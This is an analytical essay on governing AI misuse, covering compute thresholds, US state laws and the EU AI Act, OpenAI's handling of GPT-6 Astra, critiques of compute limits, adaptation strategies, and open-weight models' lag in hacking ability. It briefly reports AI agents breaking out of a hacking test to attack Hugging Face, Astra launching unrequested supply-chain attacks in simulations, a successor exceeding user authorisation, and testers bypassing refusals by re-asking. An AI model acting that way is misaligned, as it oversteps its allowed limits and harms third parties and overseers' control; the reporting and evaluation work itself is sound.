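|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission on other criteria | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft | Training: no express power. Release: the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
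| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments by the release date; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement | No |
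| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure statement from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report planned and current training, security of the weights and results of safety tests | No |

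California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) leaves developers to define their own capability thresholds. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets those thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. The state's attorney general can enforce the framework by seeking a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer breaks it. For a company with revenue just over the $500 million cutoff, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's sales. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

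The timing of the duties limits their value as a warning. A large developer must publish its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model, so the state may learn of a dangerous capability on the same day as everyone else. The developer must also send officials summaries of any assessment of the risks from models used inside the company, which could alert them earlier. But these summaries are normally due every three months, a long interval given how often companies now release models.

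New York's law nearly gave the state some control over releases. The bill legislators passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats most of the Californian duties almost word for word, and its section on developers' duties no longer contains the prohibition.

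In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a working group to design a new policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Both states kept the compute threshold but gave up the power to act on test results. Another bill in the New York State Senate would restore some of that power by directing regulators to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028.

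On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the only one to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has complied with the act. They will not have to certify that any model is safe, and because they report annually, they may examine a release months after it happens.

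The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement from January 2027. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model's abilities. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, the same as in New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). In both states, other breaches can bring penalties of up to $3 million each after a first violation. New York's penalty clause appears in a later New York State Senate bill.

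The EU has gone further in its AI Act. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that does not comply. These powers could delay or reverse the spread of a capability through a hosted service, but they would do little about an open-weight model that users had already downloaded.

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the results of any tests of their models, but it did not require them to run tests. Heim and Koessler thought that no company would want to tell the government it had no results. The order also required developers to report large training runs they had planned or already begun, whereas none of the state laws requires a developer to tell officials about a particular run before it begins.

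The order's lower threshold for biological models addressed a danger that the state laws don't cover. Those laws apply only to general-purpose models trained on broad data, so they exclude specialised protein-design tools, however much compute those tools use. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits such tools. Data quality matters more to their performance, and they need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would apply to many developers.

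The state laws cover only some human misuse. They define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A gang that directed a model through each stage of an attack on a power grid would apparently fall outside that part of the definition, although such attacks are among the misuses that worry governments most.

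The laws are also designed to keep pace with the frontier. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on how to update the definition of a frontier model, so the threshold will probably rise as the largest training runs grow. A developer that later reproduces today's dangerous capabilities with less compute may then have no obligations under the law. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

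### OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI took its model GPT-6 Astra through most of this procedure under its own rules. The company's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Models at either threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

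OpenAI first treated a new model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI therefore acted before it was sure, and a threshold must make companies do the same if it is to give any warning.

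OpenAI also slowed its training. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). The cyber threshold was probably not the only cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a hacking test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI was revising its safety rules in response (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

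On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Two days later it began giving selected organisations a version that refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would get this version "over the coming days". It plans to offer less restricted access to more users through a programme called Daybreak.

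Astra's release to the general public began only 27 days after the first warning. Public access to its hacking ability could be delayed much longer, but only if the model's refusals withstand attempts to get round them and nobody steals the weights. The ability probably existed by 7 August. The pauses in training may have postponed later improvements by a few weeks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute provided some outside evidence that the underlying ability was serious. It tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out an unrequested attack through a software supplier, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*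 (2026).

The law had little influence on these decisions. A frontier model of 2026 almost certainly took more than 10^26 operations to train. If Astra did, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the release date and to follow its own framework, but California could not have postponed the release even if it had disagreed with OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI was stricter with the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

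## Two cases against relying on compute limits

Limits on large training runs and thresholds that trigger tests both rely on a count of operations. Critics object on two independent grounds. Some think the count is a poor guide to danger, so rules based on it will cover the wrong models. Others would object even if it were a perfect guide, because they think capabilities become cheap too quickly for any control to keep them from attackers for long. They think governments should use the time they have to prepare.

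### Hooker's objection to compute thresholds

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that the thresholds of the time were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". When she wrote the essay, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere summarised the essay for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. The company had a commercial interest in the question, but most of Hooker's evidence is public and easy to check.

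She mainly argues that the relation between compute and ability keeps changing. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Language models show a similar trend. On a public leaderboard, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored about 39% at first and about 77% two years later. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

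These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they mostly concern parameter counts. Training compute also depends on how much data the model processes, so a small model trained on a lot of data can take as much compute as a larger one trained on little. However, Hooker's explanations for the trend do apply to compute. Developers now remove duplicates and low-quality text from their data, which shortens training. They also improve models after the main training run by teaching them to follow instructions or connecting them to search engines and other tools. A user can also paste a large set of biological data into a model's input, which may make the model more useful for a dangerous task without adding to its training compute.

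Anyone who sets a threshold also has to predict how much compute it will take for a dangerous ability to appear. "Scaling laws" relate a model's compute to its loss, but Hooker argues that they are much less reliable for practical skills. Each data point is an entire trained model, so many of the laws rest on fewer than 100 observations, and small errors grow when forecasters extend a trend to models many times larger. She mentions coding as an exception, because performance has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Since hacking draws on many of the same skills, compute may be a better guide to cyber risk than to biological risk.

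A compute threshold also treats two models as equally risky if they were trained with the same amount of compute, even if only one was trained to refuse harmful requests. Hooker also complained that the rules did not explain how to count the operations in models made of several specialised parts, or in products that combine several models. The European Commission has since issued guidance on estimating compute, which addresses part of this complaint but does not make compute a better measure of danger.

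Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically, like the EU's threshold for being at risk of poverty, which is 60% of median income. Each year, regulators would rank that year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks they are concerned about, and examine the top 5 to 10%. They could rank biological models separately from general ones.

Regulating only the top 10% of models in a ranking would keep the regulator's workload predictable, but it would work poorly against misuse. Suppose this year's best model can help a novice make a weapon. In three years a hundred models might be better, and one that matched this year's best would fall outside the top 10% while being just as useful to the novice. To catch it, the regulator would need a fixed threshold for dangerous ability as well as a ranking. Regulators would also have to test a great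 many models to build the index, which is the work that using compute was meant to avoid.

### The "LLM Mirage"

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab apply a similar criticism to national security. The "mirage" is the belief that the danger from AI grows with the compute used to train large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. They argue that American officials began with specific fears about weapons and cyberattacks but chose to regulate compute because they could count it. Officials never defined what they meant by the "weaponization" of AI, and limiting compute gradually became the goal.

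In their view, this made the controls easy to abandon. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on American industry and damage to diplomatic relations, but did not discuss which weapons the rule might have prevented. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue. If the government had defined the harm it wanted to prevent, it would at least have had to argue that these decisions did not make that harm more likely.

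Gupta and Reddie also think the controls do not restrict easier ways to make a weapon. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, and run them on small Nvidia computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip. Zhousidun, a dataset assembled in China, contains images for training software to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Thresholds designed for frontier language models would not cover systems like these.

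They would count a system as weaponized if somebody deliberately used it to cause serious harm or gain a decisive military advantage, or if it could already do so with trivial changes. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to recognise military targets would not count. Government-run laboratories would continually test combinations of chips, data and algorithms on dangerous tasks. In chemistry, for example, testers would ask a model to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way of making one, since a model that can describe a nerve agent may be unable to do either. If they found that a cluster of mid-range chips was enough to automate the discovery of software flaws, the Commerce Department would immediately change its chip thresholds.

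The plan therefore still includes compute controls, but bases them on test results. It becomes hard to carry out if the tests show that ordinary hardware is enough, because the government would then have to license chips that millions of people own. The military examples are also quite different from misuse by criminals and terrorists. Target recognition makes an armed drone more effective, but whoever uses it still needs the drone and the explosives. In cybersecurity, large general-purpose models have themselves proved dangerous. Eight months after the paper appeared, OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for hacking for the first time. That model was GPT-6 Astra, its largest product, rather than a small specialised tool.

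### Biological models that need little compute

The argument about specialised models is strongest in biology. Biological design tools are trained on protein or genome sequences, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a virus or to design new proteins. The main risk from chatbots is that they could lower the skill an attacker needs. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, some biological tools could instead advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible.

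These tools need far less hardware than a frontier language model. At the speed assumed earlier for a leading chip, eight chips would take less than nine hours to perform the 10^20 operations used to train AlphaFold. Training xTrimoPGLM, one of the largest biological models that Hooker discusses, took about 6 × 10^23 operations. A cluster of 750 chips, about the most that the new American rule lets a restricted customer rent without a licence, would need a little over three weeks. These figures leave out failed experiments and the cost of collecting data, but a university or a small company could still afford such projects.

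The lower threshold for biological models in the revoked American order, 10^23 operations, shows how hard it is to choose a better number. xTrimoPGLM was trained with six times that much compute, yet Hooker saw no sign that it was markedly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, would then have applied.

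Many of the tools are already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its assessors examined 57 of the most advanced and, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber". Several Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Of the tools the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, and the more dangerous tools were no harder to obtain than the rest.

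Two experiments show what such models can do. In one, researchers took a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules and reversed its objective so that it sought them. Within hours it had generated tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical warfare agents. In the other, scientists used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data as a precaution, but another team later fine-tuned the model on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus.

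This evidence shows that training compute is a poor way to find the riskiest biological models, but not that a terrorist could use them today. Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. A dangerous virus would have to reproduce in people, spread between them and cause serious disease, and a new sequence may do none of these things. Making the virus would also take laboratory skill, which remains a substantial barrier.

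General-purpose models may weaken that last reassurance. Most biological tools were written for specialists, but *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cites tests in which AI agents based on language models chose and operated several such tools. A frontier model could let a novice use a specialised model. This makes compute thresholds indirectly useful in biology, provided that evaluators test the large model with the best specialised tools.

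### When a crude filter is good enough

Heim and Koessler, responding to Hooker by name, agree that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk", but they think she misunderstands what a threshold is for. It only has to pick out a small group of models that includes most of the dangerous ones. Later tests can show which ones are dangerous.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 20 of them exceed the threshold. Five of the 1,000 are dangerous, and four of those five are above the threshold. The threshold is a very good filter, because regulators find 80% of the dangerous models by testing 2% of the total, even though it is a poor measure of danger, since 80% of the models above it are harmless.

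Suppose that two years later another 15 developers reproduce the dangerous ability with less compute than the threshold. There are now 20 dangerous models, and the filter still finds only four. The other 16 are not tested, and if just one of their developers publishes its model's weights, attackers gain the dangerous ability. The filter is useful when a general-purpose ability first appears at the frontier, but it stops working when smaller models acquire the same ability, and it may never work for specialised biological tools.

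Heim and Koessler expect the first of these failures to come gradually. They doubt that improvements made after the main training run will let a small model match one trained with hundreds of times more compute. To allow for such improvements, they suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than current evidence requires. This would help for a while, but it would also cover more models, and the number is already rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Regulators may not have the staff to examine every model above a lower threshold, but if they raise it to keep the work manageable, they will miss more of the smaller models.

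The reply also depends on the duties being light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for requirements such as registering a model with the government, where the burden of including a harmless model is negligible. For rules that stop developers from releasing models, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues say that compute thresholds should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead. A cap on training compute uses a threshold in this way, so its supporters cannot use the filter argument. They have to show that delaying the dangerous models justifies stopping a large number of harmless ones.

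Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some support well-designed thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would combine them with measures that track risk more closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the third position, recommending against using compute alone.

### Toner's case for preparing instead

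Toner agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that AI may soon make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some people would try, and that society cannot reliably stop them. She also agrees that a single success could be catastrophic. She rejects only their conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the way to deal with this danger.

This is because a fixed capability takes fewer resources to achieve every year, as she illustrates with uranium, so controls on it have to reach more and more people. In AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that tried to block a fixed capability indefinitely would end up monitoring ordinary computer owners, and would probably fail anyway.

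Many defenders of open-source AI stop there. Toner does not, because showing that controls will fail does nothing to remove the danger. She proposes that governments treat the adaptation buffer as a deadline. During this period they know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can make it less harmful. The time available for useful work is:

usable buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

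Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January 2028, and an open-weight model matches it in January 2029. If nobody recognises the skill until it appears, defenders have 12 months to prepare. If tests of earlier models give a clear warning in July 2027, defenders have 18 months. A 15-month programme to secure water companies would finish in time only with the earlier warning.

The equation also shows two ways to lengthen the buffer, and Toner supports both. One is to postpone wide availability through limited measures, such as keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, and she praises companies for running trials of how much their models help people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. She thought a clear warning had already come for one capability, helping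 novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of it. If she was right, the time to prepare for it is already running out.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests a large programme to teach the operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks and help them change their practices. Governments could also encourage companies to build the best available models into widely used defensive software before attackers have equivalent models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biosecurity, she mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease surveillance. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples. Most of the measures don't need AI, so they would still be useful even if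 defenders' models were no better than attackers'.

Toner does not promise that this will be enough. If AI advances so quickly that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, she does not "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could arrive too soon. For example, somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Defences might also take too long to build, especially if infrastructure companies prove very hard to reform.

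Recent events make the first of these conditions more plausible. OpenAI's models went from the company's High level in cybersecurity to Critical in seven months, and few water or power utilities could overhaul their systems in that time. But the buffer for Astra's hacking ability will last until attackers can get an equivalent, and nobody yet knows how long that will take.

### How a society adapts

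*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) offers a more systematic way to find defences. It divides the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Compute limits, release restrictions and model safeguards act on the first two stages. Adaptation reduces the damage, taking the capability's development and spread as given. The table applies the paper's three kinds of adaptation to a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

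| Kind of adaptation | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make a dangerous use harder or more costly | International agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Stop the use from causing the initial harm | AI tools that find and repair software flaws; networks for sharing information about attacks |
| Remedy | Limit the wider effects | Backup power for hospitals; rehearsed plans for restarting the grid; compensation |

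A simple formula, which is not in the paper, shows how the three kinds work together:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Avoidance reduces the first term, defence the second and remedy the third. If a new model doubled both the number of attempts and their chance of success, expected damage would rise fourfold. Halving all three terms would then cut it to half its original level. The gains would be smaller in practice because real attackers would switch to weaker targets, but several moderate measures could still achieve a lot together, even if none were reliable alone.

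Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". The cycle can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Adaptation requires people to agree that a problem exists, institutions to have money and skilled staff, and countries to cooperate. AI makes each of these harder because new risks may arrive before society has dealt with the last ones.

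Adaptation also allows wider access than restrictions do, because stronger defences let more people use a model's knowledge safely. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and doctors. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British AI regulation, suggests adaptation for biological design tools. The most dangerous tools might still be available only to qualified researchers, but Britain may also need to prepare for wide access to the others.

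The framework complements compute governance rather than replacing it. Heim, who co-wrote the paper, is a leading advocate of compute thresholds. The paper recommends that companies release powerful models in stages to give society time, and it lists reports of compute use and a register of large training runs among the ways to learn early where new capabilities may arise. A government that knew nothing about training runs would have less warning and a shorter usable buffer.

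### The compute controls Toner accepts

Toner is open to each part of the programme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, including tracking chips, as long as its purpose is not to keep a fixed capability from terrorists forever. Her opposition to compute controls is therefore narrower than her title, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests. She accepts export controls as a limit on who can build the largest clusters. She is pessimistic about using on-chip features to stop terrorists, but thinks that, with much more technical work, the same features might help verify a US-China agreement on advanced AI.

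She also notes that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want something close to her position. They would delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, keep China from stealing American models, and give defenders time to adapt. She objects to a permanent nonproliferation regime, which she expects to be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

Her argument is even compatible with compute controls helping against misuse, although she does not say so. If fewer organisations can afford a frontier model, fewer can publish one soon after a dangerous capability appears, and the buffer may last longer. How much longer depends on how quickly the compute needed to reproduce that capability falls.

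## How long a compute limit delays a capability

A compute limit keeps an actor from training a dangerous model until better methods have brought the compute it takes down to the limit. If the requirement falls at a steady rate, a short formula gives the length of the wait. Suppose a developer first trains a model with some capability using C0 operations, and the compute needed to train an equivalent model then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is:

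C(t) = C0 / g^t

An actor with a fixed budget of B operations can train an equivalent once C(t) has fallen to B. If that takes T years, then g^T = C0 / B, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

T = ln(C0 / B) / ln(g)

Suppose the first model took 5 × 10^26 operations, a very large run by the standards of 2025, and the actor's limit is 10^25, the EU's threshold. The compute required has to fall fiftyfold to reach that limit. The table gives the wait for four values of g, and the last column repeats the calculation for a limit of 10^24, the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty.

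| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | Wait at a limit of 10^25 | Wait at a limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.0 years | 1.5 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a much stricter limit adds relatively little delay. A limit ten times lower adds 2.1 years if compute requirements fall threefold a year, but less than seven months if they fall sixtyfold. The rate at which requirements fall therefore matters at least as much as the level of the limit, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

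### Why estimates of the rate differ

The rate of 3 is based on data covering the longest period. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, takes it from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the first stage of training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate a similar rate, about 3.5, by a different method. They measured how performance rises with compute among models built with the same techniques, and used a theory of research to work out how much of the progress over time came from better techniques. At their rate, the wait in the example is 3.1 years.

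The rate of 6 is an assumed intermediate case. It would apply if improvements outside pre-training, such as better reinforcement learning, halved the requirement again each year.

The rates of 16 and 60 come from an informal analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. The analyst grouped the models by their score on an index of ten tests and measured how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach each score fell. The median across scores was a sixteenfold fall per year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. Results for single scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither summary is very reliable. The analyst's best guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. In the example, that range corresponds to a wait of between nine months and more than five and a half years.

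One pair of models makes the faster rates more plausible. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That pace is equivalent to cutting the training compute needed by a factor of about forty a year. But the newer model also reasons at such length before answering that it costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

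The informal analysis probably exaggerates the rate for other reasons too. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests. Some of the models that first reached a given score used compute wastefully, so later developers could reach it with less compute without any new idea. Outsiders also have to estimate most companies' training compute, and choosing the lowest figure at each score tends to select underestimates.

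The slow and fast estimates also measure somewhat different things. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly methods improve. The informal analysis measured how quickly other developers catch up once somebody has shown that a capability is possible. Those developers can train on the stronger model's outputs, copy published methods and skip approaches that failed. The catch-up rate is usually the relevant one for misuse, because an attacker or a careless developer would normally be following somebody else. If a cap applied to every developer, there would be no stronger model to learn from, and the slower rates would be a better guide.

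### The wait for an open-weight model

The formula assumes that the actor has to train a model. Most attackers would do better to wait until somebody publishes one, and the best measurements of that wait concern hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the lag between closed and open-weight models. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

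AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled software does. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

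At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the interval between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which had been released five months earlier.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier for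 hacking.

AISI concluded that open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Open developers shortened the lag even though closed models improved quickly over the same period.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so an attacker's costs might differ. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle, as DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused a task and AISI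 got round this by asking again.

The study has several limitations. AISI did little to optimise the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It gives less weight to the simulated attack because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks had no defenders. Clark suspects that open models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest. He has a commercial interest in this view, having co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the longer lag on the simulated attack is consistent with it.

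The most important limitation of the measured lag is that it covers only past progress. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had caught up with models from before those jumps. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce them.

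### Kimi K3 and the jump in hacking ability

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a partial answer by jointly testing Kimi K3, a new model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was preparing to publish. CAISI had already judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it was released, though well below the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but still far from the frontier.

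| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, "arbitrary code execution", which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it and gives it initial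 access, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

The test was small because the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted what the institutes could run. The institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the test compared underlying abilities rather than what the public could obtain. They did not give a lag in months. Kimi K3 appeared three months after Mythos Preview, so its low scores are compatible with AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag.

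The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for why the model was so much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. An American official had accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. If this is right, safeguards on a hosted model both delay misuse by its users and slow the skill's spread to other models. The accusation remains unproven. Clark thinks Moonshot may instead have tuned Kimi K3 to the popular general tests, which would be a simpler explanation.

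Later evidence suggests that open models have continued to lag by a similar amount. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* that the lag in hacking was 6 to 7 months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In a separate experiment that month, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

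### Estimates for general ability and consumer chips

Epoch also measures the lag in general ability. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale.

| Comparison | When measured | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, open models (AISI) | Models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, open models (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
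| Hacking, open models (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, open models (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, open models (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
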